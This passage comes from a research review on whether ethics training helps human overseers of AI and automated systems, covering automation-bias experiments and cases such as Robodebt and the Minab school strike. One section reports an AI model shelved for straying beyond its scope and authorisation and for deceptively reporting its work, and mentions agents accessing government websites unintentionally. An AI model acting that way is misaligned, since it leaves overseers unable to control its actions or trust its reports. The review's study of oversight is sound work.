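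Not every course has produced gains even on surveys. Berry and Berenbach (2010) found in *Ethics Test Results Before and After Ethics Training* that a computers-and-society course had no effect on students' "ethicality", and that students became slightly more expedient in some ways. The test asked, for instance, how strongly students agreed that they would choose an ethical solution over an expedient one. A small drop in agreement could mean that the course made students less ethical or more honest about themselves. Daniel Berry wrote in *Revisiting after nearly a Decade* that things had changed completely by 2017.

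Students may also learn ethical theory without using it to make decisions. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which Hedayati-Mehdiabadi examined how students on a computing ethics course made decisions. The course had covered various ethical theories, but few students referred to them or seemed to apply them.

### Studies with a comparison group

A few researchers have compared people who received ethics instruction with people who didn't. In *Psychological Measurement Of Technology Ethics Education Using The REGAIN Empirical Framework* (2025), students who had completed a technology ethics course at an American university showed more awareness of potential harms and stronger intentions to seek out diverse perspectives than a control group. The researchers don't claim that the course caused these differences, which is sensible, since the two groups may have differed before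 it began.

Random assignment deals with that problem, and *Ethics vs. Abstraction* (2024) shows that it is practical in this setting. The study randomly assigned 85 students to learn a data-grouping method through either an ethical story or abstract numerical examples, then tested how well they understood the method and spotted ethical issues. The conference abstract does not give results.

The best-known experiment on software developers is older and tested a written code of ethics rather than a course. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, publishes the code as a basis for decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half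 of them that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the ACM code was the backbone, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. All participants then said what they would do in 11 situations, most of them adapted from questions that developers had posted online.

Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' decisions in any situation. In one situation, a developer could take company data home on a personal drive or stay late at the office. Among professionals, 84% of those who had seen the code chose to stay late, as did 84% of those who had not.

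This result is limited evidence about ethics training. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, the 95% confidence interval around a difference can extend 19 percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the code. The control group had also read that the company cared about ethics, which may have prompted similar thinking. And a few minutes with a code is very little ethics training. The experiment does count against the cheapest option, in which an employer hands overseers a code and expects better decisions.

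One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that reduced a car's emissions only during official tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards said they would write such software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned the scandal, and 42 said they would write the software. McNamara and colleagues suggest that familiar cases might influence developers more than codes of ethics do. That seems plausible, but students weren't randomly assigned to know about the scandal, and those who follow the news may differ in other ways.

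The experiment was a variation on a 1998 study of business students, which also found no significant effect. Several studies in other fields, though, have found that people make fewer unethical choices when a code of ethics is present. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with developers since.

### The case for engagement and awareness

The people who design these courses care about engagement and awareness because they think oversight requires more than following a procedure. Crafa and Scantamburlo argue that most work on oversight treats it as a procedure, although humans are added to allow discretion. In their view, recognising an exception takes judgement that no list of steps can fully replace, so an overseer who isn't personally engaged will follow the procedure and miss the exception. Peris and Scantamburlo, in *Models of Agency in AI Ethics Education*, make a similar argument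 for teaching future developers about their own moral responsibility, but accept that the content of training for oversight remains an open question.

The three pilots offer a little support for this. The Milan employees discussed a tool they would have to use, and they wrote about specific problems such as conflicting versions of the same file. The AI ethics researchers discussed a fictional tutoring system and tended to use stock phrases such as "human in the loop", which Crafa and Scantamburlo read as a sign of weaker engagement. The groups differed in many other ways, but this difference in their writing is a reason to train overseers on the system they will oversee.

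Seo and colleagues make the simpler argument that engineers need to recognise whom a technology will affect before they can anticipate harm to those people. This recognition is the first of Rest's four components, and the argument is hard to dispute. But general awareness might only make overseers more suspicious of everything. These studies can't rule that out, because none of them measured how often people objected to harmless cases.

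Crafa and Scantamburlo draw on virtue ethics, which holds that good character develops through habit, and they say moral exercises should be a regular practice. By their own theory, we shouldn't expect a single half-day session to change much.

A better test could reuse existing materials. Prégent and Grinbaum put both obvious and less visible problems into their fictional projects, and their trainers' guides list examples of problems participants might find. Researchers could randomly assign ethics committee members to take the course now or in six months, then test everyone on new project files with and without planted defects, counting missed defects and false alarms. A trial with the 101 appraisal experts and committee members from the pilots would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.56 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.25 would take about 500 reviewers, which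 is a lot for one team but feasible if committees in several countries took part.

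## Controlled experiments with people who check AI advice

Experiments on people who check AI advice have a big advantage over the pilot workshops because researchers usually control which advice is wrong or biased, and so can count how often people follow it. Hardly any of these experiments test a course, and none of those below tests an ethics course. But they measure how much bad advice people accept, whether knowing more about AI helps, and what happens when designers change the screen instead of training people.

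Most of these experiments concern automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, says researchers first described this bias in aviation. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two forms: following a wrong recommendation, and failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. Experimenters mostly study the first because they can easily plant a wrong recommendation and see who accepts it. The opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice, is called algorithm aversion.

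### Professionals who knew the advice was discriminatory

The largest of these experiments with working professionals comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied whether human oversight prevents discrimination, as the AI Act assumes. They first created job and loan applicants whose performance they knew. In early 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. These participants also played a game in which they borrowed money, which was then tripled, and decided how much to pay back.

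The researchers then built two kinds of AI system to predict these results. The "fair" kind used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" kind also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Finally, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. The researchers told users of the generic AI that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They told users of the fair AI that it would not. Both groups saw how much weight their AI gave to each characteristic.

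The warning made no difference to how closely people followed the advice. Neither group followed it very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still changed who got hired or funded. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women, but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, they favoured men, and Italians also lost out.

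Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by following either AI every time.

The researchers in this experiment had already explained what was wrong with the generic AI, so participants didn't have to detect the problem themselves. Their failure therefore looks more like one of motivation, which ethics training ought to help with. The result is less encouraging for a course that mainly warns "this system may discriminate", since participants had just read that.

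There are reasons not to generalize too far from this result. The warning was only a few sentences on a screen, much less than a course. People relied so little on the advice that the warning could hardly reduce their reliance. The generic AI was also more accurate (about 92% against 85% on the applicants' data), so the experiment paid people for results rather than fairness, as many employers do.

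The researchers also held interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, who saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and complained that they rarely found out whether their decisions had been right. They also thought they were better than an AI at judging an applicant's "soft" qualities, a belief that could give them a reason to override it.

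Thirteen volunteers are too few to represent 1,411 people, but if they are typical, a course that strengthens a recruiter's personal sense of fairness may not change her decisions, because she would still defer to the company. If the company prohibited accepting recommendations based on gender or nationality, the same deference would lead her to reject them. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, recommends combining training, guidelines on overriding, and continuous monitoring, none of which the experiment tested.

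### Bias that a single case cannot reveal

In a hiring experiment at the University of Washington, nobody warned the participants. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed the choices of 528 people recruited online in the United States. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two White candidates and two Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates were about equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was an unqualified decoy. Participants did the first round without AI and the other three with simulated AI recommendations, which ranged from neutral to severely biased.

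Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants showed no significant racial preference. When the AI was severely biased and the job was well paid, they favoured the same group as the AI about 90% of the time, whichever group that was. When the AI copied the milder bias of real language models, it favoured White candidates for these jobs 74% of the time, and participants favoured them 75% of the time. When a severely biased AI favoured non-White candidates for well-paid jobs, even participants who called its recommendations poor were 45% less likely to prefer White candidates than they were without AI.

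One likely reason these people followed the AI so much more closely than the European professionals did is that the candidates were equally good. Following the AI didn't mean choosing a worse candidate, and any single choice was easy to defend. The discrimination existed only in the pattern across many choices, which someone filling one vacancy can't see. A course could teach people that such patterns exist, but to find one they would need a running count of whom the AI recommends.

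Wilson and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to take a five-minute implicit association test either before or after the hiring task. The test measures how quickly people pair words or pictures, such as names from a racial group and words about status. It is close to training, since some employers use it in courses on unconscious bias. In a press release, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the University of Washington said that bias "dropped 13%" when participants took the test first, and suggested that companies might reduce bias by including such tests in hiring training.

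The paper supports a weaker claim. The order of the tasks did affect how participants treated well-paid and badly paid jobs (*p* = 0.006), but none of the differences between specific groups was statistically significant, so the 13% is only a trend. People who took the test first chose Black candidates for well-paid jobs 13.0% more often and Hispanic candidates 12.7% more often. Their preference for Asian candidates in badly paid jobs was 12.6% lower. Wilson and colleagues count all three trends as movement away from stereotypes.

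There is also no evidence that the test helped people resist the AI. The paper reports no significant interaction between the order of the tasks and the AI's recommendations. If an AI already favours Black candidates for a well-paid job, pushing people in the same direction makes the result more lopsided. The test seems to have shifted people's threshold, as described earlier, rather than made them better at spotting biased advice.

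Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed data from a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters who first looked through the AI's suggestions went on to view and contact a fairer mix of men and women than either recruiters or the AI produced alone. The data came from ordinary use of the platform, not a randomised trial, so the recruiters who started with the suggestions may have differed from the rest.

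### Physicians with 20 hours of training

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. The training covered what large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT) can do, how to write prompts for them, and how to evaluate their output critically.

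In a trial in the summer of 2025, physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's suggestions alongside their usual resources, or ignore them. The researchers randomly gave half the physicians the original suggestions and the other half a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing which version each participant had seen. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, for evidence for and against them, and for sensible next steps.

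| Measure | Original suggestions | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the effect of a planted error, because half of the second group's cases had none. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases that contained them. Participants also didn't have to look at the suggestions, and about 70% of those in the two groups chose to, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

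The trial can't show whether the course worked, because it had no untrained group. Every physician took the course first, and the researchers randomised only the errors. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, which would mean the course did nothing to protect them, or they might have lost 28, which would mean it halved the loss. The trial does show that a good deal of automation bias remains after 20 hours of training, even when part of that training is about checking the output. A hospital that relies on such a course as its main safeguard is taking a considerable risk.

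Professional experience also gives only partial protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, tutors also relied less on wrong AI suggestions than members of the public did.

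### Does it help to know about AI?

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries to see whether what people know about AI is linked to how often they defer to it. Participants had seven or ten seconds to use features such as wing shape to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from a "team member" and could change their answer. The researchers described the team member as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

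People with a little knowledge of AI showed more automation bias than people with none, and the bias levelled off only among those with the most knowledge and experience. If the knowledge caused the bias, a short introductory course could make wary beginners overconfident.

The survey can't establish whether the relationship is causal, because Horowitz and Kahn measured people's background in AI but did not change it. People with more background also trusted AI more, so perhaps enthusiasts both read about AI and defer to it. Few participants were at the top of the curve, at least for factual knowledge, since only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

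Experience with AI may also change which kinds of presentation mislead people most. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined cases where a participant's first answer was right and the AI disagreed. Participants without AI experience switched to the wrong answer most often after seeing written explanations (73% of the time), while those with experience did so most often after seeing bar charts (59%). When the AI was right and the participant was wrong, the experienced group was slightly less likely to accept the correction (47% against 51%).

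The follow-up by Kahn and colleagues had more encouraging results. They gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often (44.4% and 45.1% of trials). If training caused the difference, it reduced one kind of error without increasing the other.

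The cadets also paid attention to how well tested their adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it hadn't. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%.

But cadets differ from other young people in many ways besides their classes on AI. They were already much better at the task, scoring 77% in the practice rounds, while the public scored 52%, barely better than guessing. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The public did the task in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets did it in 2025.

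A gap between cadets and the public remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and background in AI. Cadets followed wrong advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. Background in AI did not predict these errors, which counts against knowledge of AI as the explanation for the gap. The reason might be military training in careful decisions or the academy's selection of students. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove training was responsible.

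### When the AI gives moral reasons

There is some evidence that people in general don't always keep to their moral judgements when an AI recommends otherwise, though an overseer who has thought hard about ethics might be expected to. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 165 people that adapted Solomon Asch's studies of conformity, in which actors all gave the same wrong answer to see whether a real participant would go along with them.

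Participants considered 18 dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered alone, to show what people normally say. In a second group, each participant joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same answer. A third group heard short recorded answers that they thought came from an AI, and a fourth heard the same voice add a sentence or two of moral justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm. In 12 of the dilemmas, the actors or the voice went against the usual answer.

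The voice that gave reasons swayed people considerably more than the one that didn't (*d* = 0.80). It swayed them about as much as the actors did, but with about 40 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between that voice and the actors.

Participants also wrote down their answers privately. Among those who faced the human majority, 56% of the written answers differed from what the person had said aloud, compared with only 2.6% among those who heard the AI's reasons. People seem to have agreed with the actors only outwardly but to have accepted the AI's arguments, or at least to have felt no need to hide their disagreement from a machine. Venerina and colleagues think participants accepted the AI's arguments. One participant said of the AI, "He probably has all these moral norms uploaded into him".

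This experiment suggests that a fluent moral argument can change an overseer's view of what is right, though its trolley-style dilemmas differ greatly from deciding whether to let an agent upload a patient list. The finding is still relevant because agents can attach reasons to their requests. Ethics training might protect overseers by giving them counterarguments, or it might make them more receptive to arguments that use vocabulary they have learned to respect. Both possibilities are guesses, because nobody in the experiment had taken an ethics course.

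*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, recommends that clinicians make their own assessment before they see the AI's. An overseer could take the same precaution with moral judgements, whichever guess is right.

### Changing the screen

Giving overseers more explanation often just makes the AI's advice more persuasive, so it may not correct the automation bias that remains after courses. In *AI Knows Best?*, written reasoning from the AI increased participants' reliance on wrong suggestions, while highlighting the relevant passages had no significant effect. The sepsis review describes a randomised study in which clinicians became less accurate when they used a systematically biased model, and explanations of the model's output did not fully restore their accuracy.

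*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was right 75% of the time and the researchers varied how much its interface showed. With the richer interface, people followed more of the correct advice (77.4%, up from 67.8%) but overrode less of the wrong advice (35.4%, down from 43.8%). By the formulas given earlier, with an override counted as a refusal, sensitivity rose only slightly, from 0.31 to 0.38, while the threshold for overriding rose from 0.46 to 0.75. The richer interface made people trust the AI more without making them much better at spotting its errors. That may be a good trade when the AI is usually right and its mistakes do little harm, but it is a bad one for an overseer whose job is to catch rare disasters.

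A more specific explanation would tell overseers how biased the AI is. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 members of the public, who decided whether to grant parole to fictional prisoners. The researchers adapted real criminal records so that Black and White prisoners, and men and women, had equivalent histories. Participants made some decisions alone, some with a recommendation from a simulated AI, and some with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The recommendations were right exactly half the time and the bias figures were random, so neither contained useful information.

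Daish and colleagues report that the charts made decisions significantly fairer than unaided ones. For each participant, they measured the gap between accuracy on Black and White prisoners, ignoring its direction. The average gap fell from 26.6 points without AI to 11.1 with the charts, and the gap between men and women shrank similarly.

This comparison has a serious problem because participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the charts, and chance produces bigger gaps when there are fewer decisions. Someone with no racial bias who gets 60% of cases right, as these participants did on average, will still do better on one group than the other by luck. The last column of the table shows how large that gap would be on average.

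| Condition | Decisions per person | Observed racial gap in accuracy | Gap expected from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 26.6 points | about 27 points |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 16.7 points | about 19 points |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 points | about 14 points |

Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions would not matter. But luck alone would produce almost exactly the pattern they found, so the experiment gives little reason to believe that the charts reduced bias. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%, and participants agreed with the AI about as often with the charts as without them (57% and 59%). Participants also found the version with charts harder to use. Repeating the experiment with the same number of decisions in each condition would be easy and worthwhile.

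These results don't clearly favor interface changes over training. The main advantage of interface changes is that they provide help at the time of the decision, so the overseer doesn't have to remember it eight months later. The two can also depend on each other. In the aircraft task, everyone could read how well tested the adviser was, but only the cadets acted on it. A label that shows how often an AI is right in similar cases may therefore not help overseers who haven't learned to use it.

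### Comparing trained and untrained overseers

The evidence lacks an experiment that randomly assigns overseers to a course or to no course and then counts both kinds of error. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) has part of this design. It compares a control group with people who learned about language models by role-playing the training of one. The trained group scored higher on AI literacy overall (55.2 against 51.4), and especially on understanding data. The two groups scored almost the same on the item about AI ethics (6.01 and 5.97), and the trained group was not significantly better at recognising AI's attempts to persuade them. A course can evidently teach people how AI works without changing how they answer a question about ethics. These results are questionnaire scores, so they don't show whether the training changed people's decisions.

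Qazi and colleagues already have most of what a full test would need. They could recruit physicians who haven't taken the course, randomly train half of them, and randomly give half of each group the suggestions with planted errors. If the errors lowered the trained physicians' scores less than the untrained physicians' scores, the difference would be due to the course. The cases with unaltered suggestions would show whether the course had also made physicians reject good advice.

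Testing whether training reduces the loss would take many more people than the original trial, because researchers would be comparing two losses instead of measuring one. In the original trial's registration, the researchers assumed that 50 physicians were enough to detect a loss of 8 points. On the same assumptions, they would need about 260 to test whether training had halved a 14-point loss. Trials of that size are possible outside medicine too, and researchers have already randomised training among police officers in Chicago.

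A third group could take an ethics course of the same length, which would directly test whether ethics or AI literacy helps overseers more. A fourth could practise on planted errors, with feedback after each one. The sepsis review suggests such simulations for clinicians, and they would give overseers a way to find out when they had been wrong, which the European professionals said they lacked.

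## Case reports of human oversight in use

Researchers chose what would go wrong in the experiments described so far, but in real failures several things go wrong at once. Investigators have to work out afterwards whether the overseers lacked facts, attention, time, authority, the right incentives or sound moral judgement. Of these, ethics training clearly targets only moral judgement, though a course might also give people the resolve to object.

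### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments. It relied on data matching and simple arithmetic, not AI. But ministers and officials had to approve it, staff had to check its output, and an ombudsman investigated it, so the case covers several kinds of overseer.

The system took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported for a fortnight, the Department of Human Services asked for an explanation, and demanded money back from anyone who couldn't give a good one. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income during 13 fortnights on benefits. The system would credit her with $1,000 in each of those fortnights, so she would appear to have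 hidden $13,000. The government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023).

Nobody needed technical expertise to spot this mistake. A judge quoted in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) said it should have been obvious to senior officials and ministers that many people on welfare don't earn a steady income. The Department of Social Services also had advice from 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with welfare law. Yet the proposal a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor a legal obstacle.

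The commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One intentionally misled the Department of Social Services in 2015 about whether the scheme would use averaging, and the other intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Ethics training is unlikely to prevent such conduct, because someone who sets out to mislead others already knows they would object.

The commission cleared four other people of corruption, including Scott Morrison, the minister responsible at the time. His case shows how little an approver may know about a proposal. Robodebt was one of 51 proposals in his portfolio's budget submission. The Cabinet committee sat for four to six hours at a time in the weeks before the budget and worked mainly from summaries. A more conscientious minister might have asked why the Department of Social Services no longer thought the law had to change, but the commission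 thought that officials would probably have reassured him, and that he could hardly have been at fault for accepting their answer.

Training has more to offer the people who had doubts. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director who was uneasy in 2014 because nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts. A director in the same department had the same reservations but felt too rushed to hold the proposal back. Other public servants told the Royal Commission, which investigated the scheme in 2022 and 2023, that they had felt silenced when they raised concerns.

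The departments' own lawyers did little better, taking what the Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called a "remarkably passive approach to the provision of legal advice", according to Lawyers Weekly. They often left advice in draft and didn't make sure that senior officials saw it. The acting Ombudsman also doubted the scheme's legality, The Canberra Times reported, but chose not to comment on it because his team "couldn't land a crisp, contrary view". The scheme, which the Department of Human Services had paused in January 2017, resumed after the Ombudsman's office reported that April.

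In Rest's terms, these people noticed the problem but failed to put it first or to carry their objection through. That makes Robodebt the strongest case here for ethics training, particularly training in which people rehearse objecting. But Australian lawyers have to study professional ethics to qualify, so the passive lawyers had already had some training. It may have been too long ago or too abstract, and they might have been even more passive without it.

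The case for legal training is easier to make. The commission lists four main causes of the first official's conduct: his branch's "profound ignorance of social security law and legislation", its failure to involve the department's lawyers properly, an unrealistic timetable, and unreasonable pressure from a senior manager. The commission's preferred safeguard is a procedure requiring an independent lawyer to confirm in writing that a measure of this kind is lawful before it goes to Cabinet. The commission thinks competent advice would very likely have stopped Robodebt in its original form, though this would have required somebody to tell the lawyer about the averaging.

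Many staff whose job was to check individual debt notices processed them without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS). The EDPS treats this as a failure of intentions, and recommends "robust ethical training" along with clear roles and a culture of accountability. But management set the targets, and training the staff in ethics would not have changed them.

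Robodebt may also have involved a moral failure that no staff course could have addressed. Holmes argues in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) that politicians largely set public attitudes to welfare, and should stop portraying taxpayers and welfare recipients as opponents.

The training that followed was mainly for lawyers. The Royal Commission made 13 recommendations on the legal practice and training of government lawyers, and in February 2026 the prime minister's department told the anti-corruption commission that the government had implemented most of them. This doesn't show whether government lawyers now object sooner or more firmly. The anti-corruption commission also expects the Royal Commission's changes to the budget process, and to departments' dealings with the Ombudsman, to prevent a repeat of the corrupt conduct, but it bases this on reasoning rather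 than an evaluation. One could test the lawyers fairly cheaply by giving them a fictional proposal with a hidden legal defect and counting how many finish their advice and send it to someone who can stop the proposal.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The Decoder gives an estimate of 120 children killed, while Iranian state media, cited by Egypt Independent, reported 168 children and 14 adults. The school shares a block with buildings used by the Revolutionary Guards' navy, which Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes as a lawful target.

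Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence data, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Palantir makes Maven, which ran Anthropic's Claude model. The Decoder says that Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the campaign. If 20 analysts had each worked a twelve-hour shift reviewing those targets, they would have had about 14 minutes for each one.

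AI's part in this strike is much less clear. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that the cause was unlikely to be new technology and more likely to be a common kind of human error. A person familiar with the preliminary findings said the military command had used target coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. Other press accounts, including Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), also blame over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

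Two more detailed accounts have very different implications for training. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the analyst's note was missed and computer systems didn't exchange information. By that account, the people who approved the strike lacked information that someone else in the same military had. Better databases might have saved the children, but a course in ethics or the law of war would have done so only if it had led someone to look for that information.

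The second account is worse. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings were built into the platform the military uses to develop targets. If this is right, the overseers had been told that they might be wrong and went ahead anyway. That could be a moral failure, and it bears directly on the law of war's requirement that attackers take feasible steps to verify a target.

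Officers may also have learned to click past the warning, just as programmers learn to click past an agent's requests. This would have happened if the platform put the same warning on hundreds of targets and nearly all of them turned out to be sound. The published accounts don't include how many targets carried a warning or what share of those warnings officers followed up. Without these numbers, it is hard to tell whether the officers were callous or the alert was badly designed.

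The Pentagon's inquiry might settle some of this. Investigators submitted their findings to US Central Command in April, but an official quoted by Egypt Independent said a further review was needed because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released the findings as of 26 November.

### OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra

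On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to offer it in ChatGPT and in its coding tool, Codex, in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

OpenAI shelved a new model after safety tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). It also fell short in how it told users about the work it had done. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on both counts. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that OpenAI saw what it considered high levels of deception.

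These approvers had most of what the Robodebt committee lacked: test results on the behaviour in question, an earlier model to compare it with, and the authority to cancel. Their company had also begun to build refusals into its procedures. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which a model has to pass before staff can use it. On the day of the cancellation, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November it required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release, and it acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

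None of these accounts mentions ethics training, and it's not obvious what a course would have added when the approvers made their decisions. An approver doesn't need much courage to hold back a product that has failed a test, because she can point to the result. The moral judgement came earlier, when somebody decided that honest reporting and staying within instructions were worth delaying a product for. A course might well improve that decision, which would be a reason to train the people who write the standards before the people who apply them.

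This example calls for caution, partly because it comes from the company's own statements. The press accounts don't give a passing score, so outsiders can't tell how much room there was for argument. The phrase "didn't quite" suggests a near miss, and pressure to approve usually has the most effect in close cases. Refusing may also have been easier than usual. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had accessed US and Australian government websites in ways it hadn't intended, and it had paused some development while it examined its safeguards, so a release that went wrong in October would have been very embarrassing.

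### Failures of supervision

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. According to the EDPS, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that her distraction kept her from acting in time and that Uber's arrangements for keeping drivers attentive were inadequate.

The safety driver's lapse was partly moral, since she knew she was supposed to watch the road. She would probably have answered a question about that duty correctly. Her job was to sit and watch for hours while a machine drove competently, and Sterz and colleagues thought no normal person could stay alert in a similar job. Shorter shifts, or a camera that tracked where she was looking, would probably have helped more than an ethics course.

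Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to override it. According to the EDPS, however, they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or even forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Training in how the algorithm worked might have helped with some of these problems. But even an adviser with a strong sense of fairness would still have had too much work and, in some offices, a manager who opposed overrides.

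In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to set school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisers could not change how it applied the algorithm, so their ethics hardly affected the result.

Coding agents require far more decisions from their supervisors than any of these systems. Software companies can log how often users approve an agent's requests and whether that rate rises as users gain experience, but an approval rate alone isn't enough to tell whether anyone is paying attention. The overseer in the earlier worked example saw 1,000 requests, caught 4.4 of the 10 harmful ones and wrongly refused about 50 others, so she approved about 94.6% of all requests. Someone who refused the same number at random would have the same approval rate but catch about 0.5 of the 10 harmful requests.

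Users who approve more of an agent's requests as they gain experience may have become careless, or they may have learned to give the agent safer tasks and stopped refusing harmless requests. To find out which, a company could occasionally insert a fake request that any careful supervisor should refuse, and count how many people approve it. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto the X-rays of ordinary luggage. With a few thousand users, the company could also compare people who had taken an ethics course with people who hadn't.

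### What case reports can't settle

The table gives one reading of what the overseers lacked in the four failures with the most detail.

| Case | Facts | Attention or time | Authority | Right incentives | Moral judgement or resolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt officials | Partly lacking | Lacking | Mostly present | Lacking | Lacking in several people |
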